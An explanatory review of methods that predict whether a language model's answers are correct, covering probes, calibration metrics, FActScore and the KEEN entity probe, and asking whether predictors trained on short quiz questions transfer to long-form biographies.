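# Do predictors of short-answer correctness work on long-form text?

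## Predictors of correctness for single questions, and how long answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write in the same fluent tone whether their facts are right or wrong. A correctness predictor is any method that outputs a score for how likely a model's answer is to be right. Researchers built most of these methods on short-form questions, which have one brief answer that a grader can mark right or wrong, such as the country Hungerford is in or the year Darwin was born. But people also ask for biographies, explanations and summaries. These long-form answers each contain dozens of separate claims, often a mixture of true and false. Whether a predictor built on short-form questions can predict which claims are false depends a good deal on what information it uses and on how researchers score the accuracy of a long text.

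### Predicting from the question alone

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes two scores that much later work builds on. The researchers, at Anthropic, used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the first score, P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measured the probability of "(A)". The second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", doesn't require a proposed answer. A small extra output layer, called a "head", produces this probability at the last token of the question (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's head gave 18%. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed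 before the question.

To train such a head, Kadavath and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions. They had the model answer each one 30 times, using random sampling so that the answers varied, and marked every answer against the key. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then trained the whole model, including the head, to predict the label from the question.

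They tested lettered multiple-choice questions, true/false judgements, short answers to trivia and arithmetic, missing last words of passages, Python functions, and worked solutions to school maths problems. They called the code and the worked maths "long-form", but a program either works or fails, and a maths problem has one final number. Each output got a single mark, and none was a text with many separate claims, though they hoped eventually to reach calibrated confidence in long-form dialogue.

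A cheaper method leaves the model unchanged. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every token and in every layer, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible, on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each trivia question, let the model answer once, and marked the answer. Then they averaged the activations over all the questions the model got right, did the same for the ones it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *w*. For a new question with activations *h*, the score is

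score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. In words, the score measures how far the new question lies towards the "right" end of the line. About 160 marked questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

P(IK) and this probe both give a pre-generation score, a prediction made from the prompt before the model writes anything.

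### Ranking answers, and meaning what the number says

The usual measure of how well such scores perform is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

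On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter P(IK) head of Kadavath and colleagues scored 0.864. When trained on trivia alone, it performed unevenly on other kinds of data, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on Python functions, 0.624 on school maths and 0.606 on missing last words. The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues was similarly uneven. On Llama 3.3 70B, their largest model, it scored 0.826 on trivia, 0.880 on which country a city belongs to, 0.708 on birth years, and 0.499 on school maths, which is chance. Asking the same model to state its confidence as a percentage gave 0.580 on the trivia.

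It is unclear what these probes detect. Their scores might reflect what a particular model has learned, or only that some questions are hard for every model. To check, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the question's text, without access to the model's activations. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models but did much worse on most of the other factual datasets, which they take as evidence that the activations carry information beyond the question's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved the prediction of correctness by only about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise of the test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gain. A probe applied 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before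 any stated answer, scored 0.758, against 0.641 for a word-based classifier given the same visible text, though only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong.

Comparisons between models suggest that these predictors measure both what a particular model knows and how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only model A could answer and 0.408 on questions that only model B could answer, so the score reflects a little of what the particular model knows. *FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved a question-only probe from one language model to another, which saves money. This was possible because the activations of different models showed similar patterns for questions that led to wrong answers. The transfer also suggests that a fair part of the signal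 is general difficulty. That might be acceptable for biographies, since those of obscure people are also hard to write.

A predictor's scores can be trusted as probabilities only if it is calibrated, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. Calibration means that about 80% of the answers the predictor rates at 80% are right. If only five out of ten such answers are right, the predictor is overconfident. Recent models are still often overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right.

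A model's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and reports 60% confidence on every one has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify errors. *CALIBER* (2026) reports both AUROC and calibration error for this reason. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

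### Predicting from the answer

More signals are available once the model has written an answer. The one that takes the least compute is output probability, the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. A probe can also use the activations at those tokens. P(True) has the model judge its own answer, and a simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these predictors on the same trivia questions. For Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, an average over all the output tokens had an AUROC of 0.60 and P(True) had 0.66. A probe at the end of the question reached 0.76, and a probe on the exact answer tokens reached 0.85. The exact answer tokens are the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The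 capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The predictors ranked in the same order for Llama 3 8B Instruct but over a narrower range, with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.83.

The models in that experiment answered in free-form sentences, but Orgad and colleagues graded only one fact per response, using a second prompt to locate it. The setting is therefore less like a biography than it looks, because a biography states a fact every few words.

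Semantic entropy is one way to measure agreement among repeated samples. To compute it, one draws several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes −Σ *p* log *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Five answers with one meaning give 0, and a split of three against two gives 0.67. A high value indicates that the model has no settled answer, and a low value indicates that it has one. A settled answer can still be wrong, because models repeat popular errors quite consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

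Stated confidence and output probability both take little compute, but studies disagree on which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that the winner can change with how the comparison is set up, even for identical answers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that looks up how often a model was right on similar past tasks at a similar stated confidence, shows the model that record, and combines the record with the model's new estimate. On models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this matched or beat ten-sample agreement in 23 of 24 AUROC comparisons, with a tenth of the compute for generation. The nine benchmarks covered reasoning, code, images and agent tasks, but not trivia or biographies.

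### Scoring a long answer

A biography with one wrong date is partly right and partly wrong, so scoring it requires a smaller unit that can be judged right or wrong. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use single claims, which they call atomic facts. Each is a short sentence with one piece of information. Their method, usually written FActScore, splits a text into claims and checks each one against a source, in their case English Wikipedia. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims the source supports.

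For example, given the prompt "Tell me a bio of Ingrid Solvang", about an invented botanist, the model writes: "Ingrid Solvang was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1931. She studied at the University of Oslo, wrote a guide to Arctic mosses and won the Halvorsen Prize, an award for young scientists."

| Claim | What the source has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Solvang was Norwegian | Norwegian | Supported |
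| Solvang was a botanist | Botanist | Supported |
| She was born in Bergen | Bergen | Supported |
| She was born in 1931 | 1934 | Not supported |
| She studied at the University of Oslo | Degree from Oslo | Supported |
| She wrote a guide to Arctic mosses | The guide is listed | Supported |
| She won the Halvorsen Prize | No mention | Not supported |
| The Halvorsen Prize is for young scientists | Hangs on the claim above | Irrelevant |

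Five of eight claims are supported, so the factual precision is 62.5%. If whole sentences were scored instead, and each counted only when every detail in it was supported, the score would be zero. Claims that are off topic or only elaborate on an unsupported claim are labeled "Irrelevant" but still count in the denominator.

Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers to do this for 183 people and three commercial systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average.

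Precision doesn't measure how complete or specific an answer is. If the model had written only "Solvang was a Norwegian botanist", it would have scored 100%. Changing "born in 1931" to the vaguer "born in the 1930s" would raise the score to 75%, though the reader would learn less. Refusals don't lower the score, because the average covers only the prompts that got an answer, and ChatGPT declined about 14% of prompts. Every claim has equal weight, so the prize counts as much as the profession. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she came back into the line of succession. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues more broadly that a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot express order or grouping.

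LongFact, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, tries to penalize omission. It has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics and comes with an automatic checker, SAFE, that looks claims up through Google Search. Its score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and a rough recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1. With K set at 10, the Solvang biography has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@10 of 0.56. The one-line version has two supported claims, a recall of 0.2 and an F1@10 of 0.33, so it ranks below the biography despite its higher precision. Rankings of real models can change in the same way. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, well behind GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0. The score's weak point is K. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the number of facts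 a good answer needs can't be inferred from how much models tend to write. Precision is still the natural target for judging a correctness predictor, since the predictor is supposed to find errors in what the model did write.

### How good are the marks?

People mostly agree on these labels. On the tenth of the FActScore data that two people marked, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Many disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether a man who sold metal detectors under his own patent counts as an inventor. Wikipedia also has gaps, and of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, Min and colleagues found support for three elsewhere on the web.

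Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so nearly everyone instead gives a second language model the claim, some retrieved passages and the question "True or False?". For ChatGPT's biographies, the best automatic version of FActScore estimated that 58.7% of claims were supported, where people had found 58.3%. That is excellent for comparing whole systems, but the same checker was much weaker on individual claims, and the totals matched because its false alarms and misses happened to cancel out. Its F1 for spotting unsupported claims (which balances how many of its flags were right against how many unsupported claims it caught) was 70.5 out of 100, while flagging every claim would score 58.3.

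Labeling errors matter more for predictors than for leaderboards. A probe that scores individual claims needs a correct label for each one, and if some labels are wrong, even a perfect probe would get an AUROC below 1.

Newer checkers still have this problem. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the model judges matched one of the two on 80% to 90% of a larger sample. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from cited reports and agreed with the model judge on only 69%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. People are not a fully reliable standard for long texts either. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that its tool-using judges agreed with the reference labels more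 often than human annotators did. It also cites earlier work in which an assertive tone skewed how many errors people perceived.

### One mark or many

AUROC needs items that are either right or wrong, but a whole biography can be, say, 62.5% right. Researchers can compute AUROC over the separate claims, or they can give each text one score and measure its correlation with factual precision. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If a predictor gives three biographies scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their precision is 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1, even though the first two scores are too low. If the last two precisions were swapped, the correlation would be 0.5. *FactAlign* (2024) used correlation to compare its checker with SAFE and got 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones.

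ChatGPT's factual precision on biographies fell from about 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. Any score that tracks fame will therefore correlate with precision, even if it can't tell correct claims from incorrect ones within a single biography.

Long-form prompts also differ from the questions the predictor learned from. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that all the single-turn methods they compared, including probes, assume one input, one output and one correctness label. A P(IK) head learned from questions of that kind. "Tell me a bio of Ingrid Solvang" got eight marks above, and would get a different set on another run, because the model's output determines which claims there are to mark. Kadavath and colleagues relay a related puzzle from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name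 a composite number between 1 and 100. The model can be right about three times in four by picking at random, so it is unclear what "I know" would mean. A biography prompt raises this problem many times over. A model can score well on an obscure botanist by keeping to safe generalities, or badly on a famous one by giving a lot of detail.

Researchers can try to work around this by applying a quiz-trained probe to biographies of the same people, or by turning each claim back into a short question. Either way, the predictor has to predict the correctness of claims that nobody asked for and that did not exist when it was trained.

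## A probe trained on quiz questions about an entity, tested on biographies

A biography prompt has no single right answer, but a predictor can score its subject instead. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe that estimates how much a language model knows about an entity, such as a person, a film or a football club. The probe uses only the model's activations on the entity's name, before the model reads a question or generates any text. Gottesman and Geva trained it on short-form questions, then compared its scores with the factual precision of biographies of people not used to train it. Nobody seems to have run a more direct test of transfer from short answers to long-form text.

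### From a name to a score

Earlier research on how models recall facts found that as a model reads a name, its layers gather information about the entity at the name's last token. A simple linear function can often extract attributes such as birthplace or profession from the activations there. Gottesman and Geva reasoned that these activations might also indicate how much information the model has gathered. They used the last token because these models read from left to right, so the activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole name. GPT-2, for example, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon", and the first two could begin many other names.

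To score Napoleon, they gave the model the text "This document describes Napoleon". (The name doesn't come first because activations at the first position of a text tend to be distorted.) They took the activations at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each number so that its lowest value across the entities became 0 and its highest became 1, and averaged the three layers into one list of numbers, *z*. The score is

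score = σ(*θ* · *z*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* holds one weight for each number in *z* (up to 5,120), and σ maps the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Without σ, the scores clustered around 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of (*y* − score)² over the training entities, where *y* is the fraction of quiz questions about the entity that the model answered correctly.

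Unlike a P(IK) head, KEEN predicts a share over many items, *y*, which helps because a share can be calculated for both a quiz and a biography. Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly (67%). In its biography of him, 74% of the 35 claims were supported. One error was the claim that he attended the College of William and Mary.

### The questions and the biographies

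Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a public question set covering both obscure and famous entities. They turned facts from Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia, into an average of 5.3 questions per entity, using templates such as "Who was the director of …?" They counted a question as answered correctly if the reply to at least one wording of it contained any accepted form of the fact. They trained the probe on 2,223 entities, tuned it on 555 and tested it on the remaining 694.

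Five questions are a coarse measure of what a model knows about a person. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would score 20% or less, or 80% or more, over a third of the time. Even a perfect estimate of the model's knowledge couldn't correlate perfectly with scores this noisy, so the quiz correlations probably understate somewhat how well the probe estimates that knowledge.

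Most of the entities are also not people. Only 1,092 have a question about an occupation, while 1,196 have one about a director and 1,979 about a genre. Testing on biographies therefore changes the kind of subject as well as the length of the answer.

The biographies come from the FActScore release and cover 500 further people. Min and colleagues had a dozen language models write them, then scored them with their automatic checker. Only one of the 500 people also appeared in the probe's training questions, so the probe could hardly succeed by memorising particular people.

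Gottesman and Geva used biographies written by two models, Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, a chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna averaged 51 claims per biography and declined 23% of the prompts, leaving about 383 texts to score. The Pythia texts that Min and colleagues describe come from two fine-tuned versions of the model, Dolly and an Open Assistant model, so the Pythia activations and biographies may have come from slightly different models.

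### How well the scores transferred

On held-out questions, the correlation between KEEN's scores and the model's accuracy on each entity was 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna 13B. For the biographies, Gottesman and Geva compared the question-trained probe with one they trained directly on biographies, and with each person's Wikipedia page views.

| Predictor | What it had to predict | Pythia 12B | Vicuna 13B |
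|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Probe trained on biographies | Factual precision, held-out people | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on questions | Factual precision, all 500 people | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views | Factual precision, held-out people | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Wikipedia page views | Factual precision, all 500 people | 0.47 | 0.40 |

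The question-trained probe transferred to biographies with surprisingly little loss. On Vicuna it did about as well on biographies (0.62) as on the quiz (0.60). On Pythia the gap between training on questions (0.60) and training on biographies (0.77) was wider, although the test sets differ, so the comparison is inexact. Whatever helps a model answer questions about a person also seems to help it write about that person, and the activations on the name contain some of it.

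A correlation of 0.6 is easy to overrate, because the score accounts for only about 36% (0.6 squared) of the variance in factual precision between people. If both quantities have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the person with the higher score will have the more accurate of two biographies about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The test may also have included fewer than 500 people. For the transferred probe on Vicuna, Gottesman and Geva report a p-value (the chance of so strong a correlation arising from unrelated numbers) of about 0.00002. A correlation of 0.62 over several hundred people would have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The reported p-value fits a sample of about 40, which would give a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly 0.38 to 0.78. Their p-value for page views on Vicuna does fit 383 people, so the probe and the page views may not have been tested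 on the same people.

Page views are also a better predictor than the table suggests. The table reports Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, and page views are extremely lopsided because a few celebrities draw far more than everybody else. Taking the logarithm makes them much more even. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report that a version of log page views reached a correlation of 0.65 on Vicuna's biographies, compared with 0.66 for the biography-trained probe. The probe did better in every other comparison, but for Vicuna, the only dedicated chatbot they tested, looking up the person's Wikipedia traffic would have worked about as well as reading the activations.

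Page views are a fair proxy for what a model has seen. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared entities' page views with the average log-probability that each of 22 models gives to the tokens in each entity's name, a measure of how familiar the name is to the model. The rank correlation averaged 0.70.

A variant of KEEN replaces the raw activations with how strongly they favour each token in the model's vocabulary, which gives some idea of what else the probe picks up. It performed about as well as the original. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the score, while those that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations or word fragments. Sample entities whose activations strongly favoured these topical tokens had quiz accuracies 0.20 to 0.55 above average. For example, Pythia's average accuracy was 0.35, but its accuracy on questions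 about AC Milan was 0.75.

Part of the score may therefore reflect the kind of entity, since a model can answer questions about football clubs more accurately than questions about most other things. Such cues help less when every subject is a person. This may be why a version of the probe limited to the 50 most influential tokens correlated at 0.72 with the precision of Pythia's biographies when trained on biographies, but at only 0.40 when trained on questions.

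The question-trained probe's scores are poor estimates of the percentage of a biography's claims that are correct. For Pythia, the mean squared error between score and factual precision was 0.074, a typical miss of 27 percentage points. Training on biographies reduced the error to 0.014, or 12 points. A forecast from page views also did better than the question-trained probe, with an error of 0.028 on the held-out people. For Vicuna, the difference between the two kinds of training was smaller, with an error of 0.050 for questions and 0.039 for biographies. The question-trained probe would need recalibrating on some checked biographies before a score of 0.6 could be read as 60% of the biography being right.

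### Knowledge that the model no longer expresses

Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the KEEN score changes when a model's knowledge changes. For each of 20 entities, they separately fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. On average, accuracy on questions about the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18, without retraining the probe. Accuracy fell for 256 other entities, a common side effect of fine-tuning, but their KEEN scores barely changed.

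A closer look at 85 of these other entities showed that the model's average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. Either the probe failed to detect a loss of knowledge, or the knowledge was still in the model but no longer reached the output.

They used activation patching to find out which. This means copying activations from one point in a model's computation to another. They took the activations on the entity's name from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model and inserted them at layer 30, bypassing most of the later processing. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. For Alexander the Great, it had fallen from 0.60 to 0.36, and patching restored it to 0.55. Inserting the intermediate activations into a late layer of the original model worked about equally well. The information had survived, but the later layers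 of the fine-tuned model were suppressing it.

The averages make the result look slightly clearer than it is. Gottesman and Geva chose the 85 entities because their accuracy had fallen but their scores hadn't, so it is unclear how common the mismatch is. They also counted a question as recovered if patching from any of the four layers gave the right answer, so each question had four attempts.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that KEEN tracks stored knowledge more closely than expressed knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) draws the same distinction formally. It defines knowledge of a fact by how reliably right answers score higher than wrong ones. The knowledge is external if the scores come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of an answer, and internal if they come from its hidden activations. Factual precision depends on what the model writes, so a probe of internal knowledge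 will overestimate it when the model has knowledge it doesn't express. This can happen without any fine-tuning, since a model may get a fact right when asked for it alone and wrong in a longer answer.

Refusals cause a different mismatch. KEEN's scores were lower when Vicuna or Pythia hedged on a larger share of questions, for example by answering "I'm not sure". The quiz normally counts a hedge as a wrong answer, but FActScore averages factual precision only over the biographies the model writes. A low KEEN score may therefore predict that the model will refuse to write a biography, which FActScore would not count.

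### One score for a whole biography

KEEN gives every claim about Napoleon the same score, so it can't distinguish the correct claims from the incorrect ones. Suppose a model writes two biographies of 20 claims each, with 18 correct claims in biography A and 10 in biography B. A perfect entity-level forecast would give each claim in A a score of 0.9 and each claim in B a score of 0.5.

With 28 correct claims and 12 wrong ones, the AUROC over all 40 claims rests on 336 pairs. A tie counts as half.

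| Correct claim from | Wrong claim from | Pairs | Which scores higher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 18 × 10 = 180 | The correct claim | 180 |
| A | A | 18 × 2 = 36 | Tie | 18 |
| B | B | 10 × 10 = 100 | Tie | 50 |
| B | A | 10 × 2 = 20 | The wrong claim | 0 |
| Total | | 336 | | 248 |

Across both biographies, the AUROC is 248/336, or about 0.74, close to the 0.76 that Orgad and colleagues got on trivia with a probe at the end of the question. Within either biography, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The forecast separates the two people perfectly but doesn't help find the wrong claims in a given text. Any AUROC that pools claims from many biographies may also come partly from separating well-known people from obscure ones.

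Variance gives another way to see the split. Mark each claim 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *p* be the share of correct claims in one biography and *m* the share over all of them. With biographies of equal length,

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of (*p* − *m*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The left side is the total variance in correctness, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the example. On the right, the variance between biographies is 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.17. A score that stays constant through a text can't account for any of the 0.17. If a large collection of biographies had the same split, a forecast that had a correlation of 0.6 with each biography's accuracy would account for 36% of the 0.04, or about 7% of the total.

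The split depends on how much the subjects differ. Suppose that half the claims came from ChatGPT's biographies of the most widely mentioned people (80% precision) and half from those of the least mentioned (16%), and that every biography had its group's average precision. Differences between people would then account for about 41% of the variance (0.10 out of 0.25), much more than in the example, but more than half would still be within biographies. Correctness can vary even within a sentence, since Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

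An entity-level score is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. In the example, a fact-checker with time for only 20 claims could follow the forecast, check all of biography B and find 10 of the 12 errors. Checking 20 claims at random would find about 6. A developer could also use low scores to decide when a model should look up sources before it writes, one of the uses Gottesman and Geva propose. But marking doubtful sentences for a reader requires a score for each claim.

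Gottesman and Geva acknowledge this limit with an example: KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't identify that the model lacks knowledge of which military academy he attended. They suggest that future probes could estimate knowledge of particular aspects of a subject, such as Napoleon's military career. Such a probe would still need a named entity, and, as they point out, "How does exercise influence mental health?" doesn't contain one. KEEN therefore can't be applied to many requests for explanations.

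### Newer models

The biography part of the study covers two models from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer ones. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) cites KEEN but tests its own prompt-only predictor on short answers.

Two other papers support the premise that models register whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in a model's activations that separate entities it can recall facts about from those it can't. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) applied a linear probe to the last token of the name, as KEEN does, to separate real entities from invented ones.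 It again used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

The closest thing to a replication is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tests single facts. The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each complete 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama studied in the city of". They trained a probe on the kind of features KEEN uses, the activations at the last token of the subject's name in three consecutive layers.

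They then sorted the wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the subject. To measure this, they blocked information in the name from reaching the rest of the computation and recorded how much the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the model had used something it had learned about the subject. A typical example is giving Obama's birthplace as Chicago, since the two names often occur together. They called the remaining errors "unassociated". These are closer to guesses, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of somebody the model has learned nothing about.

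The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Predictor | Unassociated errors, LLaMA | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, LLaMA | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

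So the probe on the name works well on newer models when the model is guessing, and page views again do almost as well. The probe works badly when the model has a wrong association. The Obama example shows why. The prompts "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" produce identical activations at "Obama", because the model computes them before it reaches the words that differ. A probe on those activations must give both prompts the same score, though "Chicago" is right for one and wrong for the other. Moving the probe to the end of the prompt, after the model has read which fact to supply, helped only a little.

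Associated errors are most common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind the probe mostly misses. Cheang and colleagues did not test long-form answers, but if the pattern holds there, a famous person's biography will get a high score, and a sizable share of its errors will be false claims that the model strongly associates with that person.

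The accuracy gap between famous and obscure subjects may also have narrowed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the precision of newer models' factual statements about entities at three levels of popularity, with 200 entities at each level. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision rose from 37% at the lowest level to 48% at the highest. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 43% and 46%. The method differs from FActScore's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's much wider range. If precision varies as little in biographies by current models, fame will be much less useful for predicting which biographies are accurate, and an entity-level score that depends on familiarity will also be somewhat less useful.

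## Forecasting errors in a long answer from the prompt alone

KEEN can score only prompts that name an entity. A more general predictor would use the whole prompt, whatever it asks for, to estimate how accurate the answer will be. Researchers have built several such predictors but tested nearly all of them on answers of a sentence or less. The few results on longer answers are mostly weak.

### What there is to forecast

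For a short-form question, a predictor only has to estimate whether the answer will be right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that a single confidence score is ambiguous for a long answer. A score of 70% could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct.

Studies of long answers use at least three targets: whether the text contains any error, what share of its claims is wrong, and which claims are wrong. For the invented biography of Ingrid Solvang, these targets would be "yes", "37.5%", and "the birth year and the claims about the prize".

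Whether a text contains any error is the easiest of these to label, but the label gives little information about a long text. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each claim right, independently of the others, a biography with 30 claims has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of being free of errors. At 80% per claim, the chance is about one in 800, so nearly every biography would get the same label, although a reader would much prefer one with two errors to one with fifteen.

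The share of wrong claims, which is one minus the factual precision that Min and colleagues measure, doesn't have this problem. It should even be easier to forecast than a single answer in one respect, because luck on individual claims averages out. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 30 independent claims, its precision will typically land within about 7 percentage points of 80%, whereas a single answer with the same chance is either right or wrong. Real claims aren't independent (a biography that confuses two people gets many claims wrong), so averaging helps less than this, but it may still be one reason Gottesman and Geva got higher correlations with biographies than with quizzes.

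Methods that identify which claims are wrong must work during or after the writing, because the claims do not exist until the model writes them. *LoVeC* (2025), for example, trains a model to append a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each sentence as it writes.

The prompt also doesn't determine how long the answer will be, and precision falls as answers get longer, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). A forecast of the share of wrong claims therefore has to account for uncertainty about length.

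### Training on an error rate

The right training target for a forecast is unclear even for short answers. Many probes learn from one answer per prompt, which the model generates by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that the correctness of that one answer is the wrong target, because a model that samples its answers can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

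Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives the right year 40% of the time and one of a dozen wrong years the rest of the time. Greedy decoding produces the right year, so the prompt gets the label "right", although most sampled answers would be wrong. A prompt can also get the label "wrong" when the most likely single answer is wrong but most sampled answers would be correct, each worded in one of several ways.

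Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers and use the fraction that are wrong, which they call a soft target. They prove that this fraction has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's error probability, a standard result for repeated coin tosses. With ten samples, the estimate is still rough. For the bridge question, it would typically miss the true 60% by about 15 points.

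Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)],

where *y* is the fraction of wrong answers and *r* is the probe's estimate of the risk. For a single prompt, the loss is lowest when *r* equals *y*. Kadavath and colleagues got the same effect in 2022 by repeating each question once per sampled answer, so the idea is older than the name. The newer study adds a direct comparison with single labels.

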